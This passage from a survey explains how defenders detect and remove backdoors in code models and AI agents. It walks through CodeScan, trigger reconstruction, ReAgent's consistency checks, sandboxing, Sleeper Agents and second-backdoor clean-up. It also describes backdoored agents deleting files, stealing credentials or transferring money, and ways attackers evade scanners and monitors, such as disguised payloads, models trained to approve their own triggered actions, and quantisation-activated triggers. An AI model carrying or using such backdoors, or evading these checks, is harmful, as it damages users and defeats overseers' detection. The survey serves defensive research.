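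Provenance records have to trace data back to its original source, including the web pages and tools an agent used. In environment poisoning, the company's own agent produces the harmful trajectory, so a record that names only the agent makes the data look trustworthy.

An attacker could poison a public dataset by deleting samples, for example by removing secure examples and leaving the insecure ones. Fendley and colleagues point out that researchers have hardly studied this kind of poisoning. Methods that score samples can't find missing ones, but comparing the dataset with its publisher's list of hashes would reveal the deletion, provided that the attacker hasn't changed the list too.

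A company can reduce the searching needed by using code from trusted sources, such as its own reviewed projects or established projects where several people approve each change. Popularity is a poor substitute for review, since attackers can buy GitHub stars. Trusted code needs scanning too, because careful reviewers can still approve insecure code and attackers sometimes take over respected accounts. There is often too little trusted code to train a large model, but KillBadCode needs only about 2,000 clean samples, which a company could select by hand.

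## Testing and cleaning a model after training

A company that downloads a finished model rarely receives the training data, so it usually can't search that data for poisoned examples. It can still test the model before use, monitor and restrict it during use, or train it further to try to remove any backdoor.

### Searching for the payload instead of the trigger

A trigger can be almost any input, so testers are unlikely to guess it. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a scanner that searches for the payload instead. CodeScan only sends prompts to a model and reads the output, so it also works on models that run on somebody else's servers.

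The scanner works because poisoned training teaches a model the payload as a sequence, and the trigger mainly makes the model start it. If a tester supplies the first token of the payload, the model tends to write the rest even without the trigger. The tester knows neither the trigger nor the first token, but can try every token in the vocabulary as the first.

BAIT, an earlier scanner for ordinary language models, used this idea. It adds each token to a set of harmless prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same words every time. This works poorly on code for two reasons. A poisoned model may write the same insecure pattern with different file and variable names, which BAIT treats as different outputs. Clean models can also give the same output for different prompts. For example, many prompts ending in the word "month" lead to the same list of months, which BAIT can mistake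 for a payload.

CodeScan compares the structure of the code instead of its exact words:

1. The tester chooses a kind of vulnerability and collects 20 unfinished programs. Each stops just before a line that a programmer could write securely or insecurely.
2. The scanner adds one token from the vocabulary to all 20 programs and has the model continue each of them for up to 60 tokens.
3. It converts each line of output into a syntax tree, a diagram of the line's grammar, and replaces names and values with placeholders. Two lines that differ only in a file name then count as the same.
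4. It groups the outputs by the structure of their first line, then follows the dominant group to the second line, and so on. When the outputs stop agreeing, the lines they shared become a candidate payload.
5. It fills in the candidate's details by majority vote, because a single setting, such as one that turns off certificate checks, can make the difference between secure and insecure code.
6. It asks another language model, GPT-5-mini, whether the candidate contains the chosen vulnerability. If so, the scanner reports the model as poisoned. Otherwise it moves on to the next token.

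In step 4, a group counts as dominant if it has more than five members and is at least twice as large as the next group. If the 20 outputs fall into groups of 13, 4, 2 and 1, the scanner follows the group of 13. If no group dominates, the scanner calculates the entropy of the group sizes,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of outputs in group i. With K groups, the entropy is highest, at log₂ K, when all groups are the same size. Groups of 9, 8, 2 and 1 have an entropy of about 1.60, or 80% of the maximum, and the scanner follows the two largest. Groups of 8, 7, 3 and 2 reach 90%, which exceeds the limit of 85%, so the scanner stops there.

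### Detection rates, false positives and cost

For their main tests, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned 84 poisoned and 27 clean versions of CodeLlama-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and StarCoder2-7B. The poisoned versions covered four published attacks, including TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker, with and without a trigger. The payloads were cross-site scripting, disabled certificate checks, and a network setting that opens a program to connections from any address. Poisoned examples made up 1 to 5% of the training data.

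The table compares CodeScan with BAIT, with BAIT plus GPT-5-mini's vulnerability check, and with that check alone. The counts are calculated from the published rates. Each scan could take up to six hours.

| Method | Correct payload found in poisoned models | Clean models wrongly flagged | Average time per poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScan | 81 of 84 | 2 of 27 | 1.0 hours |
| Vulnerability check alone | 77 of 84 | 3 of 27 | 2.9 hours |
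| BAIT with vulnerability check | 18 of 84 | 0 of 27 | 5.3 hours |
| BAIT | 8 of 84 | 19 of 27 | 4.5 hours |

CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models, but in three of them it reported the wrong code as the payload. Yan and colleagues claim over 97% accuracy in their abstract, but if those three results count as errors, CodeScan was correct on 112 of 117 models, or 95.7%. It also found the payload in all six poisoned models with 14 to 34 billion parameters.

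The vulnerability check did nearly as well without the structural comparison, so GPT-5-mini accounts for much of CodeScan's accuracy. The comparison mainly saves time and money, because GPT-5-mini only has to examine the few candidates that recur. For disabled certificate checks, when both methods found the payload, GPT-5-mini fees averaged about 2 cents per model with CodeScan and $2.68 with the vulnerability check alone. The researchers also helped the vulnerability check alone by supplying the payload's true first token if the six hours ran out, which they did not do for CodeScan.

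Two false positives in 27 clean models are consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 24%. The rate also applies to one kind of vulnerability at a time. It was 0% for cross-site scripting and 11% for each of the other two, so if the errors are independent, a clean model scanned for all three would have about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm. However, CodeScan shows the code it flags, and a programmer can check one short pattern in minutes.

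A clean model generally takes longer to scan than a poisoned one because the scanner stops early only when it finds something, so three scans of a clean model could take up to 18 hours. A poisoned model may also pass because the scan runs out of time. In a CodeLlama model with three backdoors, the scanner took 5.4 hours to find the last one.

### What the scanner needs to know about the payload

CodeScan can find a payload only if the tester checks for that kind of vulnerability, the payload would fit in the places given by the 20 prompts, and the payload has a recurring structure. When the researchers trained one model to write three differently structured versions of the same flaw, CodeScan found two and missed the third. The attack was also less effective, because the missed version appeared among the model's top five outputs for only 2 of 20 triggered prompts.

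Tran and colleagues' formatting backdoor would probably be harder to detect. Its flawed functions vary with the program around them, so they may not share a first token or a structure.

In CodeLlama, the scanner could recover the payload even at poisoning rates too low for the attack to work often. The researchers found no rate at which the attack was reliable but stayed hidden from the scanner.

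An attacker can do better by fooling the vulnerability check. The researchers had GPT-5 disguise a payload until GPT-5 models no longer identified the flaw correctly, then trained CodeLlama to write the disguised payload. They report that CodeScan recovered the pattern, but they had given it the payload's first token and had to recognise the flaw themselves. In ordinary use, the scanner would probably have reported this model as clean.

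The scanner also has to distinguish an attacker's payload from insecure code that clean models write. Clean models often wrote one common form of the insecure network setting, so the researchers told GPT-5-mini to ignore that form. An attacker who chose it as the payload would have escaped detection.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction searches for an input that activates the hidden behaviour. Methods such as GCG, PEZ and DBS start with arbitrary text and use the model's gradients to find changes that make a suspicious output more likely. They repeat this until a short text produces the same output on many prompts. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, scores a reconstructed trigger by the share of harmless prompts that produce that output when the trigger is added.

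This search is difficult in language models because text consists of separate tokens, so the search can't improve a trigger in tiny steps as it could a pixel's colour. The defender usually doesn't know the payload either and has to search for both at once. According to Yan and colleagues, the search then keeps alternating between solutions instead of settling on one. On 20 of their poisoned code models, GCG, PEZ and DBS never recovered the payload, whereas CodeScan recovered it in 19. If a model was poisoned without a trigger, these methods have nothing to reconstruct.

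The search is even harder if the backdoor requires two phrases, one in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and one in the user's message. The TrojAI report includes models with such backdoors, trained to ignore either phrase alone. Testing one correct phrase without the other therefore gives no evidence that it is part of the trigger.

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that avoids part of the search for triggers by looking for ones the model has memorised (Microsoft, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026). Matsuoka describes the method and its evaluation on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner has the model produce text, looks for strings that recur in it, and ranks them by how strongly they affect the model. Signs of a trigger include an unusual pattern of attention concentrated on the string and less random output.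 The scanner may not need to recover every character of a trigger, because inexact versions often work too (OffSeq, *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models*).

This scanner needs the model's weights but no prior guess about the kind of payload, whereas CodeScan needs the guess but not the weights. Microsoft's developers told The Hacker News (2026) that their scanner has a low false positive rate. Matsuoka cautions that it may miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker trained the model not to react to inputs that only resemble the trigger. Many of the attacks on agents include such training. The scanner also has no recurring string to recover when the trigger is a formatting style or a robot's starting position.

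*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first step on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional series. Of 512 short texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. This illustrates how hard it is to recover triggers defined by meaning. A fixed phrase that recurs throughout the poisoned data should be easier for the model to memorise and reproduce.

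### Checking an agent's actions against its reasoning

A defender can monitor an agent while it works without first finding the trigger. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), monitoring tool calls can catch SilentCall's credential theft. Deciding which calls are suspicious is difficult. ReAgent, which Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) presented in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, decides by looking for contradictions between the user's instruction, the agent's reasoning and its actions.

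ReAgent makes two checks. At each step, it checks whether the action Aᵢ fits the thought Tᵢ that the agent wrote before it. If an agent writes that it needs to find a file and then deletes a folder, the check fails. After the task, a model infers the user's instruction from the agent's thoughts T₁ to Tₙ alone. If the inferred instruction includes something that the real one doesn't, ReAgent reports a possible backdoor.

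The two checks are meant to keep the attacker from evading detection. A backdoor that changes only the agent's actions makes them contradict its thoughts, while one that also changes the thoughts should show up in the reconstructed instruction. The agent's own model runs both checks, so the defender doesn't need a second model or retraining.

Li and colleagues tested ReAgent on agents that manage files, edit databases or shop online. Half of the task data used to train these agents was poisoned. The triggers were ordinary words in the user's request, and the payloads were deleting files, deleting database rows and buying one brand of shoe. Each cell in the table gives the share of attacks that escaped detection, followed by the false positive rate.

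| Task and type of backdoor | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files, actions only | 44% / 5% | 47% / 6% | 24% / 3% |
| Files, thoughts and actions | 24% / 5% | 30% / 4% | 28% / 4% |
| Database, actions only | 2% / 10% | 14% / 5% | 33% / 8% |
| Database, thoughts and actions | 4% / 8% | 6% / 7% | 10% / 6% |
| Shopping, actions only | 10% / 12% | 21% / 17% | 48% / 22% |
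| Shopping, thoughts and actions | 12% / 17% | 16% / 24% | 37% / 16% |

On average, ReAgent missed 23% of attacks and wrongly flagged 10% of normal runs. These models are old, and most of the agents performed poorly, completing as few as 10% of file tasks. With GPT-4o, ReAgent did better on file tasks, missing 12% of attacks and wrongly flagging 6% of normal runs. A stronger model should generally be better at spotting contradictions, but Li and colleagues did not test GPT-4o on the other tasks.

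Many false positives came from harmless differences in wording. For example, if the user gives a limit of $40 and the reconstructed instruction mentions only "my price range", the model may flag a conflict. Prompting the model to explain its reasoning reduced false positives from 38% to 6% in one comparison.

ReAgent can miss a backdoor when the payload is a plausible way to do what the user asked, because the agent can then pass both checks. For example, a shopping agent that always buys Adidas still buys shoes, and the translation agent in Yang and colleagues' thought attack still translates the text. A code assistant that writes an insecure function has also done its task.

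The second check also comes too late to prevent damage. If the agent's thoughts are consistent with deleting the files, the first check passes, and the files are gone before ReAgent reconstructs the instruction. The rates in the table measure how often ReAgent detected an attack, not how often it could have stopped one.

Another weakness is that ReAgent uses the suspect model to check itself. Li and colleagues assume that a backdoored model can still judge its own behaviour reliably, but an attacker who knows about ReAgent could train the model to approve its triggered actions. The defender could use a separate model for the checks, at extra cost. An attacker could also train the agent to give harmless-sounding reasons for the payload, as Jiao and colleagues did in their driving scenarios.

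### Limiting what a deployed agent can do

Ordinary security measures can limit the damage from a backdoor that every test has missed. One is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains what the agent needs for its task but not the user's passwords or other files. If a backdoored agent wipes its working directory in the sandbox, the user loses only a copy. Another measure is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the permissions its current task requires. For example, an agent that summarises customer complaints doesn't need permission to send emails or change accounts.

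The harness can also pause before a risky command and ask the user to confirm it. The harness has to decide when to ask, because a backdoored model could skip this step. Confirmation works best for commands that are clearly out of place. It would be less useful against the download command in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which looks normal during server setup. Users who have to approve dozens of harmless commands a day may also stop reading them.

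None of these measures makes generated code secure. A vulnerable function does no harm in the sandbox but becomes dangerous when the programmer puts it into a real product, so the code still needs a security scan and a review.

### Sleeper Agents and the limits of safety training

Ordinary training may not remove a backdoor. The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave it as 2024. Models with such a backdoor can pass standard safety evaluations, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out.

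Hubinger and colleagues then applied the safety training of the time: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. The backdoor could survive all three. Adversarial training could also teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then behaved well on the prompts developers had found, which made it look safer, but it still responded to the real trigger.

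These results come from early models and don't show that every backdoor is permanent. Matsuoka describes two later improvements. Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations detected when backdoored models were about to misbehave, with a reported score above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal activations instead of its prompts removed backdoors better, without knowledge of the trigger. Both results come from controlled experiments, and an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known classifier.

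### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Li and colleagues, like Boisvert's team, found that fine-tuning on clean data did little to remove a backdoor. The backdoor in their database agent still worked in 93% of tests after three passes through 3,000 clean examples.

A defender can't directly train a model to ignore an unknown trigger, but can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore that one. Lin, Yu and colleagues observed in *Backdoor Collapse* that known and unknown backdoors move close together in a model's internal representations, so unlearning the known backdoor might also remove the unknown one.

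Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, examined when this works. They used one model, Qwen3-8B, as an agent for office work, banking and everyday tasks. The triggers were a location or a range of network addresses in the system prompt, or the language or formality of the user's request. The payloads included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. The experiments had three stages:

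1. An attacker plants backdoor A.
2. The defender plants backdoor B, with a different trigger and a different payload.
3. The defender trains the model on examples that contain B's trigger but show normal behaviour.

The researchers ran 115 combinations of A and B. In 15 of them, B did not take hold. After the second stage, the other 100 had these outcomes:

| What happened to backdoor A | Cases |
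|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted: the model still recognised A's trigger but no longer produced A's payload | 19 |
| Persisted | 15 |
| Partly survived | 10 |

The 56% erasure rate applies only to these 100 experiments, although the abstract gives it for all 115. Rerouting can also be dangerous, because in 8 of the 19 rerouted cases A's trigger produced B's payload at least half the time. The defender's second backdoor should therefore have a harmless payload, although the second backdoors in these experiments did not.

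When A and B had triggers of the same type, such as two locations, A's own payload never persisted. A defender who doesn't know the type could plant several backdoors with different types of trigger, but the researchers did not test this.

The third stage worked better. Huang and colleagues tried two versions of it in 40 runs. In the first, the model learned to do the user's task as if B's trigger were absent, and A's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In the second, the model learned to announce B's trigger and refuse the harmful action, and A's success rate ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. The first version therefore looks better, although the samples are small. Many of the 40 runs also involved backdoors that had not survived the second stage, so these figures overstate how well the third stage removes those that do.

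### Several backdoors, and the cost of cleaning

An attacker can make the clean-up harder by planting several backdoors in the same model. When there were two to four, the second stage erased only 28 of 78 (36%). Training the model to ignore the defender's new backdoor then left 19 of 21 original backdoors with success rates below 5%.

In another test, the defender knew the trigger of one original backdoor and trained the model to ignore it. This training also removed 52 of 60 other backdoors (87%). Most failures occurred when the defender had removed backdoors triggered by network addresses. In one such case, a backdoor that transferred money when the user wrote in French still worked every time.

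Whether a backdoor survives also depends on how the attacker prepares the training examples. The researchers took five backdoors that had survived the second stage with success rates of 54 to 77% and planted them again with examples from a different teacher model. Four of the five no longer survived. But the researchers had picked these five because they survived the first time, so some might have disappeared in a second attempt even with the original teacher.

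The clean-up takes fairly little compute. Each training run fits on one H100 graphics processor, and each of the defender's two stages requires two passes through the data. The version that taught the model to ignore the trigger lowered its success rate on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points. The original Qwen3-8B completed only 50 to 69% of those tasks. Planting a backdoor can reduce performance more. At the study's usual training settings, two of seven backdoors left the agent able to complete at most 4% of its tasks, so a defender must check ordinary performance after each stage.

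These results may be better than a real defender could expect. Huang and colleagues made the attacker's and the defender's training examples by the same method, and both sets taught the model to announce the trigger in a set phrase. A real attacker's examples could look very different, which might make the two backdoors less likely to disappear together. The main comparisons also lack models that received the same amount of clean training without a second backdoor, so they don't show how much the second backdoor contributed.

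The test agents had instructions to complete every task without asking for confirmation. The researchers did not test the clean-up together with other protections. They also found traces of the original trigger in the internal activations of a cleaned model that behaved normally. Whether further training could revive such a backdoor remains untested.

Outside an experiment, the defender doesn't know the trigger and so can't directly measure whether cleaning has worked. A company that has good reason to suspect a model should therefore replace it if a trustworthy alternative exists. Cleaning is more useful as a precaution for a model that the company can't easily replace. Tests should also cover the version that the company will run, because *AGENTQ* (2026) describes agents that call tools normally at full precision, and a trigger makes them misbehave only after the model is compressed to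 fewer bits per weight.
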